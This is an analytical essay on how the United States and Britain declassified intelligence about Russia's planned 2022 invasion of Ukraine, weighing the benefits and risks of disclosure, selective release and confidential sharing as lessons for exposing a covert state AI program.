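# Strategic declassification before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a model for exposing a covert AI program

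## What the United States and Britain disclosed before the invasion

Strategic declassification is the authorized release of secret intelligence to change what other governments or publics believe and do. In its best-known recent use, between November 2021 and February 2022, the United States and Britain announced in growing detail that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They hoped to deter the attack or, failing that, to discredit Russia's pretexts for it and keep their allies united. Russia denied having any such plan but invaded on 24 February 2022.

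A covert AI program is a state-backed effort to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) without other governments knowing. A government that discovered one would similarly have to choose whether to publish what it knew, tell a few allies, or keep quiet. The United States and Britain made that choice repeatedly in the months before the invasion, and the record of their decisions is unusually full.

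Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, place the campaign in a run of public accusations based on secret evidence that began in January 2017, when American agencies blamed Russia for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. They find the campaign's pace new, and its timing even more so, because in 2021 Washington and London were accusing Russia of things it had not yet done.

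### How a secret becomes a public statement

Governments classify intelligence documents by the damage their exposure would do, and limit who may read them. Often the fact in a document is less sensitive than the way the government learned it. Intelligence agencies call the people, intercepts and sensors that produce intelligence "sources and methods." If Russian officials read in a newspaper something that six of their officers discussed on one telephone line, they can stop using the line and question the officers.

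Downgrading means lowering the classification of intelligence, often after cutting details, so that allies or the public may see it. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the American procedure. A team drawn from several agencies sent the intelligence services the classified items it wanted to use. Experts there marked which items the team could give to other countries or the press, and withheld how they had obtained any of them. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, later said that officials from different agencies had "an opportunity to weigh in on anything before it went out the door". The Guardian quoted her in its reconstruction of the episode, which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders and was reprinted in the Taipei Times.

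Britain ran a parallel process. In late 2021 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the British government's agreed assessments, judged an invasion "highly likely". Officials then began vetting material from GCHQ, the eavesdropping agency, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) for release. The process could be fast. Dylan and Maguire cite a British insider who would see highly classified material on his desk one day and in public the next. From early February 2022 a new unit, the Government Information Cell, released the cleared material in languages including Russian, Ukrainian and Mandarin.

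The word "intelligence" covers very different things at the end of such a process, and Dylan and Maguire separate three:

- **Raw intelligence** is the original material, such as an intercepted call or a satellite image. The satellite photographs that American officials handed to *The Washington Post* in December 2021 belong here.
- **Finished intelligence** is an analyst's assessment of raw material. The document that came with those photographs, with its estimate of the force Russia would gather, is the nearest public example from the months before the war.
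- **An intelligence-led statement** is a public claim that rests on intelligence without showing it. Britain made one in January 2022 when it named the man Moscow supposedly had in mind to lead Ukraine.

Most of what Britain and the United States released before the invasion was of the last kind and was heavily sanitized. The main exceptions, according to Dylan and Maguire, were satellite images that outsiders could verify and confidential briefings to trusted journalists.

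### The two build-ups of 2021

Russian troops first massed near Ukraine and in occupied Crimea in the spring of 2021, officially for training. American agencies picked up signs that Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to argue for military action. Advisers told President Joe Biden about a week before the speech, and he telephoned Putin and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than American officials had feared. The next day, the Russian army declared its exercises over. When the two presidents met in Geneva in June, Putin hardly mentioned Ukraine.

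The second build-up began in September, alongside a large annual exercise called Zapad. Analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the exercise was too big and oddly composed. By mid-October, Jones writes, Biden's advisers had brought maps to the Oval Office showing an attack on several fronts, in which two forces from the north would take Kyiv within days and Russian military intelligence would remove President Volodymyr Zelensky. Russia was stockpiling munitions and food where its troops were deployed. The plan to take Kyiv went beyond what American analysts had imagined in the spring, which was at most a land corridor joining the Donbas region in Ukraine's east to Crimea.

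### The private channels: Moscow, the allies and Kyiv

Through November most of this knowledge was shared privately, through two channels, the first of them to the Kremlin. In early November Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA and a former ambassador to Moscow, to tell Putin what the United States believed and what an invasion would cost him. Dylan and Maguire, writing in 2022, describe a private meeting between Burns and Putin, but Burns later said, in an account carried by the Taipei Times, that they spoke only by phone because Putin was isolating himself on the Black Sea coast. Burns told Putin that the United States believed Russia was preparing to invade. Putin ignored this and complained about a US warship. Burns also had three combative face-to-face talks with Putin's security officials. When Biden asked him afterwards whether Putin was going to invade, he said yes.

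A private warning of this sort lets an adversary know that his plan is no longer secret, without informing the public or exposing the source. Biden continued to talk to Putin directly, holding a two-hour video summit on 7 December and a final prewar phone call on 12 February.

The other disclosures went to allies and to Ukraine. Biden shared some details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October. In mid-November Haines went to Brussels and presented the case to the intelligence chiefs of the NATO countries, and Richard Moore, the head of MI6, supported her. She also briefed the 30 ambassadors of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, using intelligence that her staff had moved to a lower classification level for the meeting. Many of the officials she briefed did not believe the case she presented.

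The CIA and MI6 sent Kyiv its first written warnings, in memos, at the end of October. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told Zelensky in person in Glasgow on 2 November. On 12 January Burns gave Zelensky more detail in Kyiv, telling him that Russia intended to seize Hostomel, an airport northwest of the city, and fly in airborne troops to speed the capture of the capital. A month later Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was much vaguer in public, saying that "a rapid assault on the city of Kyiv" was one possible line of attack.

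Allies did not always see the raw material either. The most sensitive items often reached them with their origin obscured, and one European foreign minister remembered the Americans saying, "You have to take our word for it." But when the White House blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks on Ukrainian banks in February, it said it had given Ukraine and European partners the underlying intelligence. One European official recalled sitting through classified American briefings and reading the same information in *The New York Times* a few hours later.

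### The public releases

The first big release was a *Washington Post* report on 3 December 2021 that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. Jones calls this a deliberate leak and a trial run for public disclosure, in which intelligence officials spoke off the record and supplied the declassified document, a map and the photographs. The public had little way of knowing that officials had supplied the material. Two days later, in an interview on WVXU's *Russia is planning military action toward Ukraine as soon as next year* (2021), the host described the papers only as documents that the *Post*'s reporter, Shane Harris, had "obtained".

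The document showed Russian forces gathering in four places. An official who confirmed the report in CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with 175,000 troops* spoke of 100 battalion tactical groups, the Russian army's basic combat formations, with armor and artillery. CBS and the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence warns of Russia planning massive military offensive against Ukraine* (2021) both put the number of soldiers already there at about 70,000, while DW's *US claims Russia planning Ukraine offensive* (2021) gives 94,000. On either figure, the forecast of 175,000 meant that the force would roughly double or more. Biden's count on the day of the invasion was consistent with that forecast, as he said that Putin had moved more than 175,000 troops into position.

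In January the disclosures shifted from the size of Russia's army to the pretext Russia would use for invading. On 14 January both the Pentagon and the White House accused Moscow of preparing a false-flag operation, an attack staged to look like someone else's work. Asked about a CNN report, White House press secretary Jen Psaki said that Russia had already placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to sabotage its own proxy forces there, and that they were trained in urban warfare and explosives (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and FEMA Administrator Deanne Criswell*, 2022). She also said the invasion could begin between mid-January and mid-February. It began more than a week after that period ended.

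Two releases about a puppet government followed. On 20 January the United States named four Ukrainians, two of them sitting members of parliament, whom it accused of acting for Russia. On 22 January Britain's foreign ministry published *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022). The ministry said it had information that Moscow was looking to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of the Ukrainian parliament. It also named four other former politicians with links to Russian intelligence, some of them in contact with officers who were planning the attack. The statement ran to a few paragraphs, contained no intercept, image or assessment, and did not indicate how sure the analysts were. A BBC correspondent, writing in *Russia-Ukraine tensions*, called it "remarkably short on detail".

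On 28 January American officials disclosed that Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals near the border. This disclosure was more like the December release than the Murayev statement because it concerned physical preparations. Russia would have had little need for fresh blood if it were only bluffing.

The most contested claim came on 3 February. Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, told reporters that Russia was considering a propaganda video of a fake Ukrainian attack, with false explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. According to the State Department's transcript (2022), Price said the video was "one of a number of options" and that Washington did not know whether Russia would use it. He described the information as newly declassified but showed no evidence, and a reporter challenged him on the spot. Britain said it had reached the same conclusion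 from its own analysis. Announcements like this one, which expose a false story before its author can tell it, are now called "prebuttals".

In the last two weeks before the invasion, officials repeatedly warned that an attack was imminent. On 10 February the intelligence agencies told the White House that the invasion would start around 16 or 17 February. The next day, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022), Sullivan said that an attack could begin "any day now", possibly before the Beijing Olympics ended on 20 February, but he did not give the agencies' dates. He told Americans in Ukraine to leave within 48 hours. He also denied a report that Washington believed Putin had made his final decision. The latest intelligence, which he said had gone to all 30 NATO allies, did not include a definite order to invade.

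When Moscow announced that some units were going home, Price said on 16 February that the United States saw "more Russian forces, not fewer" (PBS NewsHour, *State Department says Russia has increased troop presence on Ukraine border*, 2022). Two days later Biden went further than Sullivan had, saying he was now "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade and that he expected an attack within days, with Kyiv as a target. Good Morning America reported that when Biden was asked how he knew, he replied, "We have significant intelligence capability."

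Putin recognized two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine as independent states on 21 February. The next evening, American officials took 15 minutes to approve sharing an urgent warning with Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who was in Washington. Kuleba later said he had received details of the Russian units, their targets and the order of their moves. The invasion began before dawn on 24 February, on three fronts.

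### What lay behind the claims

Officials have never fully explained how they knew of Russia's plans. Jones writes that the October briefing to Biden drew on satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. The evidence for the images and intercepts is much firmer than the evidence for human sources.

Satellites supplied the most obvious evidence, and anyone could check some of it because commercial companies were selling pictures of the same camps. Findings drawn from publicly available material are called open-source intelligence. Accounts of the intercepts are harder to reconcile. People who had seen the evidence said, in interviews carried by the Taipei Times, that none of the intercepted military communications mentioned an invasion, though some involved actions that made little sense without one. Two others pointed to intercepts from the Main Operations Directorate, the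 small unit of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the planners also avoided the word "invasion". Ukraine contributed to the general flow of intelligence. Since 2014 the CIA had helped it build twelve secret bases near the Russian border, where Ukrainian officers intercepted Russian communications and passed them to American analysts.

It is unclear whether anyone close to Putin was an informant. The journalist Bob Woodward has written of a "human source in the Kremlin", and the CIA had a well-placed informant until it smuggled him out in 2017. But one person who saw the 2021 material said, "No human source detected." Human sources may well have corroborated peripheral details. Haines rejects the idea that the agencies simply found the plans.

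Dylan and Maguire note that the public releases drew on this collection unevenly. From November into January, the warnings relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive imagery. The January and February claims about pretexts probably came from more sensitive material and were the hardest for outsiders to test. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, notes that commercial satellites and phone cameras had already given the public a detailed picture of what Russia could do, and that the declassified claims added what it intended to do. Publishing more of the raw material would not necessarily have made that intent clear. The military intercepts, as those witnesses describe them, did not mention an invasion, so a reader would still have needed an analyst to explain why the orders pointed to one.

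## The case for making the intelligence public

The officials who chose to publicize intelligence in the winter of 2021 did not want to repeat the American response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, which Jones calls "tepid and tardy". The Russian soldiers who took Crimea wore masks and unmarked uniforms, which let Moscow deny its role. Dylan and Maguire report that senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from telling the public, or even NATO, what they had learned about Russia's actions. NATO published commercial satellite pictures of Russian forces near Ukraine's border but could add little to them.

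Jake Sullivan and several of his colleagues had served in the Obama administration, and Biden had been its main envoy to Kyiv, which he visited six times as vice president. Western intelligence officials were also thinking of their decisions to keep quiet about Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 and its intervention in Syria in 2015. Two weeks into the war, William Burns told senators that as a diplomat he had seen "too many instances in which we lost information wars with the Russians", according to CQ Congressional Transcripts' *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2022).

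### Why private warnings were not enough

American officials tried private briefings before making the intelligence public, but the Europeans were doubtful. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024), a TIME article that draws on more than a dozen current and former officials, includes one senior American intelligence official's recollection of their reply: "You guys always overreact to these things." Avril Haines recalled that after Biden heard of these doubts, he told his team, "We need to start sharing intelligence."

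The team had perhaps two or three months after the NATO briefings of mid-November, because American planners expected the attack in winter, when frozen ground would carry tanks. Intelligence agencies usually need weeks to process a single declassification request. Sanctions were even harder to prepare, because Europe depended on Russian oil and gas and the US Treasury wanted measures that would hurt Russia while sparing America's partners. Governments that did not expect an invasion had no reason to begin that work. Jones writes that Washington eventually struck a deal with the doubters, who could keep their own view of the intelligence as long as they started planning in case the Americans were right.

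Putin was also counting on European hesitation. In a speech in April 2022, Burns (2022), in *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, described four beliefs he thought Putin held the previous November:

- Ukraine would not resist effectively.
- The Russian army would win quickly and cheaply.
- European leaders were distracted and averse to risk.
- Foreign currency reserves would protect Russia's economy from sanctions.

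Publishing intelligence could do little about the first two bets, but it could weaken the bet on Europe, and with it the bet on the reserves. Burns told the Senate committee that Putin had not expected Germany to show such resolve, or sanctions on Russia's central bank, which made much of the reserves unusable.

Finally, the Russian plan depended on a false pretext, and exposure does more damage to a plan that requires people to believe something false than to one that relies on force alone. Jones says officials also counted on private analysts to confirm some of their claims. That confirmation would carry more weight than the word of a government accused of misusing intelligence over Iraq.

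### Three purposes and five motives

Jones treats deterrence as the overall goal of the prewar disclosures and identifies three purposes that served it. The administration wanted to counter the disinformation that Russia would use to justify an invasion. It also wanted to unite its allies, above all in NATO, so that they would help Ukraine with arms, money and diplomacy if war came. Finally, it wanted to reassure NATO's eastern members that Washington understood the danger to them and would keep its treaty promise to defend them.

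Dylan and Maguire take a longer view. They ask why states use intelligence to influence outsiders at all, and find five motives:

- **Support gains.** A government uses intelligence to justify its own actions. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams to Parliament to defend breaking off relations with Moscow. In 2022 the disclosures helped governments defend sanctions and aid to Ukraine against the charge of "Western aggression".
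- **Action gains.** A government tries to change what its partners decide. In 1917 Britain showed American officials a decrypted German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, in the hope of bringing the United States into the First World War. In 2021 the partners in question included France and Germany.
- **Resilience gains.** A government warns people about a threat so that they can protect themselves, as Britain does with its published terrorist threat level. An example from the Ukraine crisis, which Jones describes, is a set of advisories that American cybersecurity agencies issued in January 2022 to help defend infrastructure at home against Russian hackers.
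- **Incrimination gains.** A government exposes what an adversary has done or is about to do, in order to embarrass it and raise the cost of going on. The famous case is the American display at the United Nations in 1962 of spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Dylan and Maguire think this was the main motive over Ukraine.
- **Third-party pressure.** Journalists and private investigators may publish first, using satellite images and social media. A government that stays silent then loses control of the story and has to explain what it knew.

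Eric Green, who ran Russia policy on the National Security Council staff, told Calabresi that the White House worried about the public learning later that officials had known about the invasion plan and said nothing. "That would be an untenable situation," he said. He also argued that a war on this scale created "a duty to inform the public", a reason that holds whether or not publication changes what anyone does.

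The motives overlap in practice. The 3 February claim about a fake atrocity video incriminated Russia, gave allies a reason to prepare, and led viewers to distrust similar footage.

### How a release was supposed to change behavior

John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman at the time and later the National Security Council's, summed up the idea of a prebuttal for Calabresi: "you can beat a lie to the punch if you know it's coming". If Russia staged an atrocity and broadcast the pictures with no prior warning from Washington, nobody outside could say with confidence for some days who was responsible, and cautious governments would wait for the facts while Russian troops crossed the border claiming to be rescuers. If Washington had described the operation a week or two earlier, reporters would recognize the footage, investigators would know which details to check, and a minister who preferred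 to wait would have a weaker excuse. Russian planners might foresee this and drop the operation.

Timing matters a great deal here. Jones points out that the video claim came just as the lower house of Russia's parliament was about to consider recognizing Ukraine's separatist regions as independent, a moment when evidence of a massacre would have been especially useful to Moscow. A prebuttal also needs a particular lie that someone can predict. A state hiding an AI program might never stage anything and could simply deny that the program existed, in which case this part of the argument would carry over poorly. (That is an inference from the Ukrainian case, which involved no such program.)

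Publishing the intelligence made it harder for allied governments to dismiss the warning. A prime minister who doubts a confidential briefing can do nothing without having to explain why. Once the same claim is in the newspapers, opposition politicians and reporters ask what the government knows and how it is preparing. He then has to accept the warning or defend his doubts in public and risk looking foolish if Russia invades. Drafting sanctions becomes the safer choice, even if he still thinks Putin is bluffing. Dylan and Maguire think the public releases were probably meant to put this sort of pressure on Paris and Berlin while the private briefings continued.

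Haines told the Senate committee that sharing intelligence had "paid real dividends in helping facilitate collective action". She was speaking about sharing with partners and allies, much of which happened in private, so her testimony is better evidence for sharing intelligence with allies than for making it public.

The same difficulty affects Jones's third purpose. NATO's eastern members hardly needed persuading that Russia was dangerous, and the ambassadors of the three Baltic states had agreed with Haines in November. They wanted to know whether Washington would stand by them. Sharing secrets helps to answer that question because a state that risks its sources on an ally's behalf shows that it values the ally. Biden reinforced the message on 2 February by approving about 2,000 soldiers for Germany and Poland, while the Pentagon moved another 1,000 from Germany to Romania. Most of the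 reassurance came from private briefings and these visible deployments, though publication added a commitment that voters in Warsaw or Tallinn could hear for themselves.

The last audience was Putin. Publishing the intelligence repeated in public the message that Burns had carried to Moscow in November. In theory, a leader who reads his own plan in a newspaper expects his opponents to prepare for it, which would make the attack harder to carry out. He also has to wonder who talked. His security services start looking for informants, he tells fewer people what he intends, and he may revise the plan, all of which takes time. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, told Parliament on 25 January that exposing Russian plots was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". This use of intelligence, which scholars call coercive disclosure, did not prevent the invasion.

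Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has made perhaps the most enthusiastic case for the campaign. Her article *The Weapons the West Used Against Putin* says Washington had never revealed so much about an adversary so quickly and in such detail. In *Open Secrets*, published in Foreign Affairs, she argues that because the truth came out before the lies had taken hold, the United States could rally its allies and coordinate severe sanctions quickly, while Putin was left wondering who in his government American agencies had compromised. She adds that countries outside the alliance, which officials mention less often, found it harder to "hide behind Putin's lies and side with Russia".

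Burns made the narrower claim in April 2022 that by revealing some of its secrets the United States had "made it harder for Putin to obscure the truth" of his aggression, and he called the disclosures one contribution to a wider strategy. In March he had told a House committee that the work was "not without risk", DefenseScoop reported. All these judgments were made after the invasion had proved the warnings right, several of them by people defending their own decisions. They are good evidence of why officials published the intelligence, but weaker evidence that publishing it worked.

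### The route to publication

Biden decided in principle, fairly early in the crisis, to declassify some of the intelligence, and told the agency chiefs to begin. Individual items then needed their own approval. The first requests were emails on a classified network, but as the numbers grew the White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the practice into a procedure. Calabresi's account of it, as it stood by early 2024, runs roughly like this:

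1. An official on the National Security Council staff sees a piece of intelligence worth publishing and asks Sullivan for permission to try. He agreed about two-thirds of the time.
2. The council's intelligence staff rewrites the item to hide where it came from, and sends it to ODNI by classified email.
3. Fewer than ten officials at ODNI handle the request. A standard form records who wants the item, who will use it and by when, the proposed wording, the origin of the intelligence and the reason for releasing it.
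4. ODNI agrees on a final wording with the agency that produced the secret. That agency can object, and some cases went up to Burns or the heads of other agencies.
5. A spokesman announces the result or an official gives it to a reporter, usually together with commercial satellite pictures, news reports and other public material.

Sullivan insisted that intelligence professionals, not the White House, had the final word on each item. Defenders consider this veto very important because politicians had overstated the intelligence on Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The council also set rules for its own requests. Each had to serve a stated goal and rest on an assessment in which analysts had high confidence. For Ukraine, the goal could be helping Kyiv on the battlefield, strengthening NATO or keeping the United States out of the war. The confidence rule is less strict than it sounds, because analysts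 can be highly confident that Russia is considering a fake video, as in the claim of 3 February, without knowing whether Russia will make one.

Officials learned to ask agencies to clear single facts, maps or graphics, since the agencies would seldom clear a whole report. They also learned to replace secret images with public ones. For the *Washington Post* story of December 2021, the team found commercial photographs of the same troops that American spy satellites had already spotted. These gave readers evidence they could check without showing Russia how good the secret cameras were. Using commercial satellite photographs this way works only for things visible from above.

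Some intelligence officers disliked the disclosures, and officials on every side told Calabresi that the people who had classified a secret were often the most reluctant to release it. Many changed their minds after seeing how the White House used their sanitized material. Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, welcomed Britain's new Government Information Cell, saying that "intelligence is only worth collecting if we use it". Dylan and Maguire think that having intelligence chiefs lead the effort in both countries eased their officers' fear of reckless politicians.

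### From Ukraine to China, Iran and Kosovo

Requests to downgrade intelligence multiplied after the invasion. Calabresi writes that ODNI had once received one or two a month, and that by early 2024 it sometimes received many more than that in a day. These figures do not measure how much intelligence was made public. Some requests were for private or covert uses, and ODNI would not say how many. The White House was trying to make something public about once a week.

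Much of the new material still concerned the war. In March 2022 the United States told its allies that China was considering Russia's request for weapons, and it repeated the warning in 2023. Jones classes these confidential messages as reassurance because they showed allies that Washington trusted them with sensitive findings. American officials also published intelligence on Russia's Black Sea blockade and on Iranian and North Korean help for Russia's army.

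Other releases were unrelated to Ukraine. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Kirby described what China might do in response, including firing missiles into the Taiwan Strait. The White House hoped that missiles would cause less shock if people expected them. After the war in Gaza began in 2023, it twice released intelligence to support its claim that Hamas was using al-Shifa Hospital as a command center. That December it accused Iran of supplying the drones and cruise missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were using to attack ships in the Red Sea.

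Kosovo shows how fast the procedure could move. On 24 September 2023, more than two dozen armed Serbs killed a Kosovar police officer. Three days later, an intelligence agency called the White House to report that Serbia was massing troops and heavy weapons near the border. Sullivan approved a request to publish, the agencies cleared the intelligence in two days, and on 29 September Kirby told reporters about the tanks, artillery and mechanized infantry. European governments joined the Americans in pressing Serbia, Britain announced that it would send more troops to Kosovo, and within days the Serbian forces were pulling back. Defenders of disclosure hope for this sequence, but it is hard to say how much of it the disclosure caused, because the British reinforcements and the diplomatic pressure came at almost the same time, and Serbia may never have meant to invade.

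Even supporters acknowledged failures. Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, told a conference in July 2023 that disclosure had deterred Russian arms deals with China and Iran. But months of releases did not stop North Korea from arming Russia, and Iran kept supplying the Houthis.

By 2024 Sullivan was claiming broader benefits. He told Calabresi that declassification could help with disinformation, the government's habit of classifying far too much, and public distrust of intelligence agencies. It could plausibly build trust if the published claims keep proving accurate, but a large error would presumably damage that trust.

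Supporters of strategic declassification disagree about how far it should go. In April 2022, Harrington urged the agencies to "lean into this strategy" in Project Syndicate's *Why US Spies Should Keep Making Headlines*, and Kirby hoped that nobody would ever "put it back in the bottle". Burns was more cautious, saying that September that the tactic had worked because Biden used it "very carefully and very selectively", and that it was less useful for intelligence on cyber threats, according to Defense One's *Sharing Secrets Has Been ‘Effective’ Against Russia, But the Tactic Has Limits* (2022). He wanted disclosure to remain "the exception, not the rule", because careless handling is the surest way to lose good sources.

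Jones, writing in July 2026, agrees with Burns. He does not expect the pace of early 2022 to become normal, because every release puts sources and methods at some risk. But he expects governments to keep disclosing intelligence, for two reasons taken from the Israeli scholar Ofek Riemer. Disclosure is a way to display power and win attention in a crowded media environment, and it can sometimes upset an adversary's plans without force. According to figures from 2024, the White House was trying to publish intelligence once a week. That is about 50 attempts a year, compared with an estimated 50,000 classified reports a year from American agencies, or roughly one attempt for every thousand reports.

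Much will also depend on who is president. Jones attributes the campaign partly to Biden's long experience with Ukraine and his tolerance for risk. Any president has the legal power to declassify, and a former CIA official told Calabresi that this "declassification weapon" would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

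## The case for secrecy or confidential sharing

Even a careful president can do harm by publishing intelligence, because the adversary learns more from a release than what is written in it. People who worry about this would rather keep the evidence secret, or share it confidentially with an organization that many governments trust.

### What a sanitized report still gives away

Jones points out that every declassified report identifies a person or organization that the United States is secretly watching. Even if officials don't say how they learned of a plan, the person who made it can list the people and phones that might have exposed it. He can also give each subordinate a slightly different version of his next plan and see which version Washington announces.

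When few people know a secret, exposing it leaves few suspects for the leak. This suggests that an informant inside a covert AI program would be in particular danger if only a handful of people knew the program's real purpose.

Supporters of disclosure count the adversary's hunt for informants as a benefit because it wastes his time and makes him distrust his staff, but that benefit is lost if he finds an informant. Jones also reports, citing American intercepts, that Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans in public. Whoever told reporters about those intercepts also revealed to Moscow that Americans could still overhear some of its officers.

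The display of spy-plane photographs during the Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a successful disclosure, but American intelligence officers were unhappy about it afterwards. Carnegie and Carson quote two internal memos from March 1963 in *Secrets in Global Governance*, a study of how states handle sensitive evidence. One contains a warning that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In the other, the CIA's director passed on an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Intelligence agencies have an interest in secrecy, so these memos are better evidence that the CIA believed the disclosures had done damage than of how much damage they did.

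Publishing intelligence can also prompt the accused to destroy evidence. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of places where Serbian forces had killed civilians. According to Carnegie and Carson, this alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the sites, dig up the mass graves and scatter the remains. Although the photographs supported the accusation, releasing them made it harder for investigators to prove.

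The harm from disclosure depends on whether the target can adapt. A government may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear site but lack the money to move the work underground, or it may already have known about the satellite. The troop estimate of December 2021 probably did little harm to American intelligence collection, since commercial satellites showed the same camps. The later claims about puppet leaders and fake videos carried more risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much harm those claims did, since an agency that has lost a source has good reason to keep quiet about it.

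### How regular release becomes selective

Officials publish perhaps one intelligence report in a thousand. The Biden administration adopted eight principles for choosing which to release, which Jones summarizes, including that a release should support a defined policy objective. A finding that weakens the government's case will seldom pass that test, so the published reports can mislead as a group even if each one is true.

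The best-known case is an unclassified paper on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that American intelligence agencies published in October 2002. Three days earlier, they had given Congress a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment on the subject. The public paper was much shorter and had largely the same main conclusions.

The classified estimate recorded serious disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive program to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminum tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread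 chemical or biological agents.

The public paper included little of this. It reduced the nuclear disagreements to phrases such as "most analysts" and "some believe", named no dissenting agency, and left out the Air Force's objection. It also dropped many uses of "we judge" and "we assess", so that estimates read like facts. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing these qualifications had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. By then American inspectors had found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program in Iraq, and Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the United Nations had become a well-known example of misused intelligence.

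The need to protect sources cannot explain these omissions. Iraq could not have learned who was spying on it from the name of a dissenting American agency, and the White House declassified the main dissents nine months later, after the invasion.

Using intelligence publicly can also put pressure on the analysis. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, describes a Vietnam War dispute over the size of the insurgent forces. CIA analysts, working from captured documents and interrogations, reached more pessimistic conclusions than the military. The White House eventually made the CIA back down because the military's figures supported the administration's public case for its strategy. If a government regularly uses intelligence to argue its case in public, its analysts know which findings will be useful before they write them.

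Defenders of the Ukraine releases reply that intelligence professionals rather than politicians made the final decision on each one. The other principles in Jones's summary required officials to weigh the benefit of a release against the risk to sources, make the release credible and easy to understand, and send it through the agencies' normal coordination channels.

These rules address the fear that politicians will invent or exaggerate intelligence, but they guard less well against selective release, because in 2002 the intelligence agencies prepared the misleading paper themselves. An official can confirm that a sentence is accurate and exposes no source without considering whether the rest of the file would change how readers see it. None of the eight principles, as Jones gives them, requires a release to mention dissent or state how confident the analysts are. Britain's statement about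 Yevhen Murayev gave no confidence level. Requiring every release to report dissents and confidence levels would probably put few sources at risk, as the later publication of the Iraq dissents suggests.

### Why secrecy still mattered in 2022

Soon after the invasion, a group of scholars argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that intelligence success no longer depended on secrecy. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, replied there that people were drawing this lesson too quickly. Everyone could see the Russian army gathering, he noted, but informed observers disagreed about whether it would launch a full invasion, make a limited attack or just try to frighten the West into concessions. Images of the buildup were consistent with all three. A war would harm Russia so much that a sensible analyst could expect Putin to hold back.

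Rovner infers that something beyond the public material must have convinced the officials who changed their minds. American spokesmen knew about Russian deceptions before they happened, which suggests unusually good access to Russian communications. Washington did not publish everything it had, and Rovner thinks secret briefings probably supplied the details that persuaded doubtful allies.

Rovner's argument is plausible, but he made it three months into the war without knowing what the briefings contained. Private briefings often left out the sources too. Some doubters may simply have been persuaded by the Russian army's movements as February went on.

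Rovner's argument about what came next is stronger. Before the war, American military cyber teams had helped Ukraine look for intruders in its networks, which requires secret knowledge of how Russian hackers operate. During the war, the United States gave Ukraine intelligence that helped it attack Russian ground forces and warships. Rovner adds that intelligence officers could one day open quiet talks about ending the war, and that someone would have to monitor the peace. If Washington had exposed an informant in January to embarrass Moscow, that informant could not have helped Ukraine in March. A government deciding whether to publish therefore has to weigh the immediate political gain against uses of the source that it cannot yet foresee.

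Rovner also doubts that the Ukrainian case shows how public intelligence affects leaders who dislike its message. Biden had called Putin a killer a year before the invasion and was ready to believe the worst. Rovner thinks a better test will come when the evidence contradicts what policymakers already think.

### Giving the evidence to a trusted body

Pure secrecy is a problem when many countries must act together, because they will not punish a violation they do not know about. Carnegie and Carson describe a disclosure dilemma for a state that has evidence that another state has broken a rule. If it shares the evidence widely, other governments become more willing to punish the violator (the incrimination benefit), but the violator and anyone else paying attention will learn how to avoid being caught (the adaptation cost). The dilemma exists only when both effects are substantial. A state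 that wants to protect a guilty ally, for example, has no reason to publish.

Sanitizing the evidence seems to solve the problem, but Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why it often fails:

- **The missing details may be the useful ones.** If peacekeepers hear only that one side broke a ceasefire, and not where or when, they cannot check the claim or collect more evidence.
- **The audience has reason for distrust.** The accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, and he has removed exactly the details that would let a skeptic test what he says.

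Sharing raw evidence with close allies avoids both problems but reaches too few people. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a case before the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret bomb program but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

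They propose that an international organization can act as a "bank vault" for such evidence. The process has three stages:

1. A government hands over its evidence in confidence. A briefing team might meet a few senior officials and leave papers that go into a safe.
2. The organization's experts test the evidence against other sources. If the organization has inspectors, they can use it as a tip and go to look.
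3. The organization announces its conclusion and keeps the original evidence secret. If inspectors have found proof of their own, it can publish that instead.

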